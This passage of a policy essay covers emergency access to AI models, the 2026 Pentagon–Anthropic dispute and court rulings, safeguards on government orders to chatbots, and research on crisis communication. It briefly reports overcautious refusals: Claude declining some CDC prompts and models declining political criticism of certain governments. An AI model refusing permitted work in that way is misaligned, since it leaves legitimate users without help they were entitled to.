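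A provider could copy the arrangement for people it has already vetted. A hospital security team with Defense Access, for example, could get Red Team capabilities for 24 hours by giving a reason, and a reviewer would read the log the next morning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such an override in its published terms for cyber access. To avoid the Norwegian result, the provider would have to keep overrides rare enough for people to review every one, and treat frequent use as a sign that the ordinary tier is too restrictive.

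Review afterwards suits some capabilities much better than others. A doctor who misuses an override to read a neighbour's file harms one patient, and the hospital can stop it happening again. If a user asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, a review the next morning comes too late to withhold the answer. For information that dangerous, a provider should require approval beforehand, even in an emergency.

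### Volunteers and poorer countries

Trusted access favours organisations that are already well connected. An applicant to Anthropic needs a paid plan, and OpenAI's life-science scheme requires an existing agreement. The US government reviews the top cyber tier and has already shut out foreign users once. In the Ebola outbreak of 2026, some of the people with the most urgent questions worked in Congolese clinics, and few of them would probably pass a vendor's security review.

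Volunteers have a similar problem. Retired nurses and off-duty programmers turn up in most disasters, often with real skills but no current employer to vouch for them. Individuals can get Anthropic's lowest tier of cyber access, which covers a good deal of useful work, but the higher tiers are only for organisations.

Defenders reply that a health ministry, a hospital or WHO could sponsor people by enrolling in advance, adding volunteers as they arrive, and taking responsibility for what they do. Current terms only partly allow this. In Anthropic's upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and OpenAI barred customers from extending cyber access to third parties.

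Anthropic's rules for "managed services" may be a better template. Under them, an approved company's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf, and the customer receives the finished work without prompting Claude. Similarly, a regional laboratory could take questions from fifty clinics by phone and send back answers that a virologist had checked. This would be slower than direct access, but the clinics would need no accounts, and they would get a specialist's judgement as well as the model's output.

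Extra access for responders doesn't help people who can reach neither a specialist nor a sponsor, such as the man with the warm insulin. They still need good public answers about first aid and medicines, and a company that neglected those answers because it had a vetted tier would be leaving out most of the people in any disaster.

### Stolen and shared accounts

Valuable accounts attract thieves, and criminals have already used hijacked police email accounts to forge emergency requests for user data. Anthropic requires multi-factor login at every tier, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier must use a phishing-resistant type and give up long-lived access keys. These measures make theft harder, but neither they nor technical identity checks stop an employee from abusing a legitimate account or lending it to a friend.

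A provider can limit the damage from a stolen login by granting each user only the access their job requires. A thief with a poison centre's login should get toxicity data but no help breaking into a network. Anthropic already separates cyber and biology access in this way. The provider can also check logs for possible signs of theft, such as a burst of unfamiliar questions at 3 a.m. In an emergency, those questions may also come from a night shift dealing with a chemical spill, so the provider needs someone on duty who can ring the centre before cutting off its access.

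## The case for letting governments set the rules in an emergency

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets into their trusted-access schemes and on what terms. People who want governments to set the rules in an emergency think companies shouldn't make these decisions when lives are at stake. If the evacuation in Toledo had gone wrong, voters could have removed the officials responsible, legislators could have questioned them, and a court could have examined what they did. The public can't vote out an AI company's chief executive. Officials also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence reports and daily counts of empty hospital beds. A single government rule would also bind every provider, so people in the same flood would be less likely to get conflicting answers from different chatbots.

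The argument is strongest while an attack is under way. A company executive who could block a military use of AI then would have a veto over the country's defence without having to answer for the result. Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, wrote in April 2026 that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

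Governments already have a modest version of this power over the media. US broadcasters must carry national emergency alerts whether or not they agree with them. A similar duty for chatbots to show an official evacuation order to anyone in the affected county would be hard to object to, because it would add a message without removing any other content.

Government control also makes it easier for the vendor to know who is requesting an exception, for instance that it is the army. But it makes it harder to trust that the emergency is real, because the body that declares the emergency also gains power from it.

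### The missile question

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested this position in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic let them use it for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

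In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse Claude's help in stopping hypersonic missiles if they were heading for the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two accounts of the answer, both from anonymous sources. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

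In a Washington Post version of the story, the weapon was a nuclear missile, and an unnamed defence official characterised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

Michael later gave two accounts under his own name. In a March court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to a red line. The court's quotation from the declaration mentions neither Amodei nor missiles. On a podcast that month, he described giving Anthropic a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese missile. He recalled the company answering, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that," according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He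 Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

The podcast account, which comes from Anthropic's main opponent, supports the company's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence. It doesn't rule out the phone-call answer, because the talks went on for months and Amodei could have given a clumsy reply in December before Anthropic made a firm offer. It is still unclear what he said that day. According to Albergotti, by 24 February Amodei was telling the Pentagon that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

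Claude would probably have worked even without the phone call. The court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so an officer who used Claude against a missile without permission would have risked a legal dispute afterwards.

A model can still refuse because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. This case is much closer to the problem of refusals in an outbreak than the missile question, and Anthropic dealt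 with it by giving a known user extra access, without any government order.

### "All lawful uses"

Michael concluded from these talks that exceptions don't work, because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon instead wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Another unnamed official said that Anthropic's two categories had large grey areas and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Michael said in Fortune (2026) that a company can't sell AI to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things", using the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

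The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons. Amodei replied that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

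The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to fill defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Nolan describes the Act's powers as intended only for emergencies, but the president can issue a priority order without declaring an emergency. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to make AI companies hand over safety information, a much smaller demand than requiring them to supply a product.

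Experts disagreed about whether the Act could force Anthropic to comply. The regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied a version of Claude for autonomous weapons. The government could fairly have replied that it wanted the same model with two sentences removed from the contract. No court had to decide, because the government used the supply chain label instead.

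### The blacklisting and the courts

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

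The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining reason for the exclusion was that it didn't trust the company. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair hearing. She also held that the law in her case covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a company openly insisting on contract terms.

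The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a broader law from 2018. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but said the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would not do what the military needed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying she thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts and warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand.

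The majority's concern about new versions is reasonable. At an earlier hearing, a government lawyer said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the Pentagon and its suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, which should catch many such restrictions. The same concern also applies to every other AI vendor.

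The government's claim of urgency is less convincing. The D.C. Circuit cited "an active military conflict" when it refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet the military kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to unnamed BBC sources cited in 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026). A former official told the BBC that Claude was too deeply embedded to remove painlessly. This explains the delay, but a department that relied on Claude in combat for seven months could probably have given Anthropic a week to respond before excluding it.

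The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. The case was still open in late November, with the designation under the 2018 law in place and the other designation set aside.

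Neither ruling gives the government power over what Claude tells the public. The dispute was mainly about the government as a customer. A customer that dislikes a vendor's terms can go elsewhere, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, disagrees with her decision but also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. An order about what chatbots tell the residents of Toledo would impose government power on people who never signed a contract with the government, so it needs a much stronger justification.

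### Exceptions, permission or no vendor limits

The missile question is about how to write rules for events nobody has seen yet. A vendor can write exceptions in advance, grant permission case by case, or impose no limits beyond the law.

Requiring a government to get the vendor's permission case by case is unsuitable for an attack that leaves 90 seconds to respond. The vendor would need a working line to the government and someone on duty at all hours with a security clearance and enough knowledge to judge the request. Asking permission is more reasonable for slow decisions. A new surveillance programme takes months to build, so a meeting with the vendor would add little delay.

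Exceptions written in advance require no phone call, and both sides can test the model on them beforehand. An exception can also cover a whole class of uses. One clause allowing automated defence against incoming weapons would cover nearly all of Michael's examples, which were a missile, a drone swarm, and a laser protecting a base full of sleeping soldiers. The official's remark about tactical operations is a good objection to a list of narrow exceptions, since a commander under fire can't stop to check whether a drone swarm is on the list. Even the broader clause might miss something, such as a crewed aircraft on a suicide mission, where the defence would kill people.

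With no vendor limits, the military can act quickly and doesn't have to interpret a company's terms. But the government's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful. Declaring an emergency can also unlock further legal powers, so "all lawful uses" is the only one of these arrangements that could loosen automatically in an emergency. A vendor that signed before the emergency might have agreed to things neither side had discussed.

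Anthropic also has a stronger claim to set one of its two limits than the other. The ban on autonomous weapons rested largely on reliability, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails. A lawful use can still go wrong, for example if a model mistakes an airliner for a missile. The ban on mass surveillance was more of a political judgement about how much a state should know about its citizens, and an elected legislature has a better claim to make that judgement than a company does. Albergotti notes the view in Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set such rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive.

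A sensible contract could combine broad defensive exceptions with a version of break-glass access. In an attack the contract didn't foresee, the military would use the AI immediately, without contacting the vendor first. It would log the use and report it within days to the vendor and a congressional committee, so that people outside the chain of command would know what had happened.

### How governments have used emergency powers

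The case for government control assumes that governments use emergency powers mainly to deal with emergencies. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) examined this using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't isolate the effect of declaring an emergency. Some of the difference may come from whatever led to the emergency, since wars and coups damage democracies with or without a declaration.

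Emergency powers don't clearly save lives, either. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' constitutions with their losses in natural disasters. In disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power. Alternatively, countries with weak public services may write stronger emergency clauses, in which case the clauses didn't cause the extra deaths.

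The COVID-19 pandemic provides the closest evidence on speech. By early 2021, Human Rights Watch had counted at least 83 governments that had used the pandemic to justify violating free speech or peaceful assembly. In March 2020 Hungary made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to spread false or distorted claims that hindered the response. That May, police detained a man who had criticised the prime minister's handling of the pandemic on Facebook, and another who had posted about his local hospital emptying its beds. Prosecutors charged neither man. Hungary ended its state of emergency that June, but the offence stayed in its criminal code.

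In July 2021 Thailand banned messages that could frighten the public and let its regulator order internet providers to cut off those responsible. The ban was worded broadly enough to cover true messages, so a similar order to a chatbot company could have stopped a model from telling people in Bangkok that the hospitals were full.

Orders to AI companies would also be harder to notice than arrests. When Hungarian police took a man from his home over a Facebook post, he could tell reporters, and his neighbours could be angry. If a government quietly told a provider to stop its model from discussing hospital beds, users would get vaguer answers, and most would not know that the model could have given better ones.

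### What chatbots write about governments

Some models already seem more cautious about governments that punish criticism. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Board asked the models for seven kinds of political criticism, such as pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

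The requests were in English and came from a user in Australia. As a group, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles, but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

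The Board couldn't determine the cause. It suggested that models may absorb bias from their training data, or that companies may have weighed legal risks. The study covered only seven kinds of request, and writing a limerick about a king is very different from explaining how a disease spreads. It didn't test emergency rules, but its results suggest that one country's restrictions can affect answers given to somebody in another country, in this case Australia, without any government issuing an order to that country.

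A separate study, published in *Nature* in May, found that ChatGPT's answer to whether China is a democracy depended on the language of the question. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expected governments to try. In an emergency, a state could fill the web with its own account of events, which a chatbot that searches the web would find and repeat.

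### Safeguards for an order that changes a model

Suppose a health ministry responds to an outbreak by ordering every chatbot in the country to stop saying that the virus spreads through the air. Democracies usually limit such powers through legislative approval, sunset clauses, court review and publication of orders, and each of these limits would need some adjustment for chatbots.

Legislators can't vote on every order within an hour, but they can decide in advance which kinds are allowed and require a vote within a week for any order to continue. The threshold could be low for orders to display an official alert and much higher for orders to withhold information. The ministry should also have to explain why a milder measure, such as a link to its own advice, wouldn't be enough.

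A requirement like that does little if officials treat it as a formality. One of the laws used against Anthropic required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. Lin found that Hegseth had sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no such measures. Pentagon regulations also called for a risk assessment from the department's under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Whoever certifies that an order governing chatbots is needed should be independent of the ministry that wants it.

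Sunset clauses work best when renewal depends on someone other than the official who benefits. US presidents can renew national emergencies themselves every year. Congress can vote to end one, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Under South Africa's stricter constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first needs 60% of the members. But during COVID-19, the government relied on a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures month by month, and the extensions continued for about two years. A limit on orders to AI companies would therefore have to apply under any emergency law the government used.

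Software makes a sunset clause easier to enforce. A provider could put the end date into the system instruction, so that the ministry's rule expired after 14 days unless a new order arrived. But a company can't simply remove on a set date what a model has learned in training. Emergency orders should therefore apply only to system instructions, filters and search sources.

Courts can act quickly when somebody asks them to. When media organisations and lawyers challenged Thailand's ban on frightening messages, the Civil Court suspended it about a week after it took effect. In the Anthropic case, a California judge blocked the government's measures within about a month, but a final ruling took until August, when most outbreaks of panic would be long over. A hearing within days on whether to suspend an order therefore matters most. The law should also let users and newspapers bring the case,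 because a company that depends on government contracts may prefer to obey quietly, especially after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

None of this works if the order is secret, so the ministry should publish the text on the day it takes effect. The model's answers on the subject should include a notice that a government order limits them. Some details may have to be published later, but a judge and a legislative committee could see those immediately. Outside researchers should also be able to ask the model the same questions before, during and after the order. Without a record of its earlier answers, they would struggle to tell whether a vague reply about the virus resulted from the ministry's order, the company's caution, or the bias that the Oversight Board found.

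## How the public responds to candid and to withheld information in a crisis

Some people want AI to answer more freely in an emergency, partly because they expect residents to decide better if they hear everything known about a chemical plume or an approaching storm. Others want stricter limits, partly because they expect frightened people to misread details, rush to the wrong place, or stop listening when the advice changes. Researchers have studied how the public behaves in floods, fires, bombings and epidemics for decades, so some of these expectations can be tested.

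This evidence concerns safety-critical information and ordinary facts about the event. It has little bearing on information hazards, which AI providers withhold to keep them from attackers rather than to prevent panic.

### What the manuals recommend

The CDC trains officials in a method called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC). Its six principles are to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first matters because people often come to prefer the source that reached them first, according to the CDC wording in ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*. Being right can include saying what isn't yet known and what the agency is doing to find out. CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* also tells officials not to over-reassure people, since the aim is "calm concern".

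WHO's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017) gives similar advice and grades the evidence for it. WHO commissioned reviews of the research on 12 questions, and a panel of experts turned the results into recommendations. These are the findings behind the main ones:

- *Speed.* Rumours take hold when there are no early messages.
- *Stated uncertainty.* Telling people what is and isn't known mostly has good effects, though the public often misunderstands probabilities, and so do experts.
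- *Specific actions.* Vague messages confuse people. Advice does harm if people can't follow it, for example because the service it sends them to is closed.
- *Plain language.* Technical terms can stop people from protecting themselves.
- *Consistency.* People are more likely to believe and act on a message that they hear from several sources.

The panel made a strong recommendation in each case, based on evidence of moderate quality. It relied on field reports as well as controlled studies. The reviewers found no long-term studies of trust or uncertainty, too little research in poorer countries, and few tests of how to word an uncertain message. The CDC describes its method as evidence-based, but it last updated the chapters of its *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual* between 2014 and 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

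Speed, accuracy and consistency sometimes conflict in a crisis. The first message is more likely to be wrong, and admitting a mistake makes an agency's messages inconsistent. A press officer can correct a mistake at the next briefing, which much of the same audience will see. A chatbot usually can't reach someone who closed the conversation an hour ago, so its first answer should include when the information was current and when to check again.

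### How rare panic is

Disaster researchers have found little support for the fear of panic, an old reason for keeping bad news from the public. Clarke (2002) summarises five decades of research on floods, earthquakes and tornadoes, in which panicky behaviour was rare. It was rare even in the German and Japanese cities that the Allies bombed in the Second World War, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. In a recent review, *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, Aguirre (2025) similarly concludes that people leaving burning buildings mostly act with a purpose and look after one another.

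Families also tend to stay together. In a 1965 flood in Denver, 92% of the families that evacuated left as a group, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. According to the same paper, people usually panic only when several conditions coincide: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People who cannot escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. Mawson (2005) adds that having familiar people nearby calms people and makes them less likely to flee.

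A chatbot can remove some of the conditions for panic by telling people which roads are open, how long they have and where to get help. A false report that the last bridge is about to close could help create those conditions.

*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* describes some evacuations in which people looked after themselves and failed to coordinate. It adds that observers often say afterwards that people "panicked" when they had made reasonable choices with little information. In *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma*, Moussaïd and Trauernicht (2016) report on an experimental game about escaping danger. Players took as much risk to help others in an emergency as in normal conditions, but time pressure meant that they helped fewer people, and the more selfish players became more selfish. The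 players were risking small sums of money, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of real disasters.

Expecting the public to panic can itself cause harm. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* warns that officials who expect panic may withhold information, and that people who don't know why they need decontamination may refuse it. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reviewed 21 sources and found the same pattern among emergency services. But 13 of the 21 were theoretical papers, and only one tested whether responders who believe disaster myths prefer different tactics from those who don't. The evidence that panic is rare is much stronger than the evidence about how much harm expecting panic does.

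The public can also cause trouble without panicking. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the area. Each family had a sensible reason to go, given the confusing information that week, but an evacuation that large can block the roads for those in most danger. This problem is a better argument than panic for stricter limits on what AI systems answer, but it is mainly a reason to say clearly who should leave, who is safe at home, and why.

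### Confirming a warning

People seldom act on the first warning they hear. They phone relatives, look outside and turn on the news, behavior that disaster researchers call milling. For its 2005 report *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 survivors of the World Trade Center attack by telephone. In the north tower, which was hit first, survivors took a median of three minutes to start leaving the lower floors and five minutes to start leaving the floors nearest the impact. Before leaving, they talked to colleagues, gathered their belongings and helped others.

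More detailed warnings can shorten people's search for information. Researchers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security tested mock phone alerts and found that people understood 1,380-character messages better than the 90-character alerts then in use. Regulators later raised the limit to 360 characters. The extra length helped because it left room for the hazard, the place, the deadline and what to do.

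Some people now use chatbots to check emergency warnings. Someone who has just received an evacuation order on their phone may ask whether it is real and whether it covers their street. If the model has found the order on the county's website, it should confirm the order in its first sentence and link to it. A refusal to discuss the event, like Meta's after the attempt on Trump's life, would make the user look elsewhere when they have little time. A wrong denial would be worse. If the model finds nothing, it should tell the user that the order may be too new to appear in search, and that they should follow it while they check. Official alerts are occasionally false, but leaving home for a few hours is usually far less harmful than staying in the path of a fire.

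### False alarms

A cautious model might tell everyone near a hazard to leave. If nothing happens, some of them may ignore the next warning.

Evidence from tornadoes supports this worry. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), a survey of residents by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Residents' own estimates of the false-alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate, so it isn't clear how the effect works.

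False alarms may weaken the public's response less for hurricanes than for other emergencies. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents who had been through two hurricane threats in the summer of 1996, and reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. People can follow a hurricane for days and see that it only just missed them, which may make an unnecessary evacuation easier to forgive.

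In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, students decided whether to salt a town's roads, using forecasts that were sometimes wrong. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) reports that slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether students followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and the quality of their decisions. This suggests that a chatbot would do better to say "the forecast gives your area a 30% chance of flooding" than to tell people to leave without explaining why.

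### Mask advice in 2020

US advice on face masks is a well-known case of officials reversing themselves in an emergency. On 29 February 2020, the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they were "NOT effective" (Michigan Public, 2020). On 3 April, the CDC recommended that everyone wear one.

Officials gave two reasons for the change. The CDC cited new studies showing that people without symptoms could spread the virus. PolitiFact reports that Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, said officials had earlier advised against masks because they feared a shortage for medical workers. The first reason is an honest change of mind. The second is harder to defend, because a shortage doesn't justify telling people that masks don't work. Adams's message also said that health workers needed masks, and readers could see that this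 contradicted the claim that masks don't work. In July, Fauci told NPR that the mixed message had been well meant but "detrimental".

During the mask shortage, it was sensible for each person to buy masks, but together the buyers could have left nurses without any. Officials could have said that masks probably helped a little, that hospitals needed the medical ones more, and that the public should use cloth. This would have protected the supply without a claim they later had to withdraw, though an unknown number of people would still have hoarded medical masks.

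The reversal didn't stop people from following the new advice. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities were running a national survey when the CDC changed its recommendation. *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* (2020) reports that the share of people who said they had worn a mask rose from 49% to 61% within days. The rise was bigger, at 17 points, among people who strongly trusted infectious-disease experts. However, only 448 of the 3,933 respondents answered in the later period, and they differed greatly from the earlier group. For example, 84% were people of colour, compared with 29% before. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment can't fully correct such a large mismatch.

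*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* found that 7% of the comments it analyzed on the CDC's Facebook page were furious about contradictory guidance on masks. One commenter recalled that "red flags went up" when the government called masks unnecessary. These commenters chose to write, so their comments can't show how much trust the CDC lost overall. Masks and the CDC also became partisan issues that spring, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reversal.

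### Experiments on uncertainty and changed advice

Experiments can separate these effects, although they measure what people say on a screen. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, while the rest read that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups then learned that, according to the best research, the figure was nearer 40%.

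Before the bad news, people who had read the confident version and people who had read the version admitting uncertainty trusted the official equally, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the confident version. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further. However, the confident official had also promised more, including an end to restrictions, so some of the difference may be a reaction to a broken promise.

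Admitting uncertainty can reduce trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three British studies in which 6,489 participants saw an estimate of how many COVID-19 patients would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was low or uncertain. They trusted the figure less and were less inclined to use it, and explaining why the evidence was weak made no difference. Telling people that the evidence was good didn't raise trust.

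The two results are compatible. In Batteux and colleagues' study, an official gave the estimate as a range and said that the vaccine was still the best available option. In Schneider and colleagues' study, the warning cast doubt on the whole estimate without saying what to do about it. If the evidence is poor, people should rely on it less, so the loss of trust may be justified. But if a chatbot attaches the same warning to every answer, users learn to discount its good information along with its guesses.

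Drawing attention to changes in official advice can also reduce trust, but a short warning that advice will change can limit the damage. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, showed 1,399 Americans descriptions of official advice that stressed either how much it had changed or how consistent it had been. Stressing change lowered the perceived trustworthiness of health authorities from 5.17 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale. Other participants first read a 98-word message explaining that advice changes as the evidence improves, and among them the drop disappeared.

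When the advice had stayed the same, this forewarning made people see the authorities as slightly less expert. So a model should include it when the advice is likely to change, for example before a scheduled forecast, and leave it out when the advice is settled, as with instructions for stopping a nosebleed. In all of Gretton and colleagues' examples, the advice became more cautious, as the mask advice did. People may react differently when officials relax their advice.

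How far trust affects behaviour is also uncertain. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment with about 1,700 people that succeeded in raising trust in science. The people with higher trust were no more willing to keep their distance or wash their hands, and slightly less willing to wear masks or get vaccinated. Honesty may therefore protect an adviser's reputation without making people any safer, though it still gives them more accurate information to act on than confident reassurance does.

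### People using chatbots in disasters

Very few studies have looked at how chatbots affect people's decisions in a disaster. *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) summarises two experiments that Shupei Yuan presented at a conference in October 2025. In the first, 433 people used one of three versions of the US government's online flood advice: a fixed page, a page with a comment box, or a page with a chatbot.

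People who used the chatbot felt that the process treated them more fairly, and this feeling was associated with a lower sense of risk. They also thought the outcomes were less fair, which was associated with less willingness to evacuate. This is worrying because a pleasant conversation could make a flood seem less dangerous. But the chatbot could discuss only a narrow range of subjects and may have repeated itself, which might have caused the effect. A second experiment, with 190 people and a different chatbot, found no significant effects. Nobody in either study was in a flood, so the results are a reason to test today's models rather than to keep people away from them.

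University of Florida's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities Prepare for Florida Hurricanes* describes a more encouraging study, in which Xinyan Zhao, Yuan Sun and colleagues built chatbots on GPT-4 for Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida. The 441 participants used versions that differed in formality and in how far they adapted to the user's culture, and these differences affected what people thought of the chatbot. The experiment compared chatbots with one another, so it is better evidence about how to design one than about whether residents prepare better with a chatbot than with a leaflet.

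Another planned experiment, *To run or not to run*, will show people disaster alerts in a simulated social media feed and measure how credible they find the alerts and how anxious they feel. Researchers could run a similar test on chatbot answers by showing people the same facts about the same storm, with and without the usual disclaimers, and asking what they would do next.

### An answer to a hurricane question

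Suppose a hurricane is due tomorrow evening. The county has ordered everyone in evacuation Zone A to leave, but not Zone B. A woman in Zone B lives with her father, who needs an electric oxygen machine. She asks a chatbot whether they should go now or wait for an order. A model with live search could answer like this:

> Leave this morning. Your father's machine needs power, and he will be much harder to move if the electricity fails or the roads flood. As of 7:10 a.m., the county has ordered Zone A to leave and says it may add Zone B today. Its evacuation page is linked below. Call the county's emergency line now and ask for a shelter with backup power, and for transport if you need it. If you can't get through, go to family or a hotel inland, outside the evacuation zones, after checking that the place has power. Take his medicines, chargers and any spare oxygen, and keep the oxygen away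 from flames. The worst weather should arrive after 6 p.m. tomorrow, though that could shift by several hours. The next forecast, due at 11 a.m., may change the timing, but don't wait for it. Never drive through floodwater. If you're trapped or he has trouble breathing, call 911.

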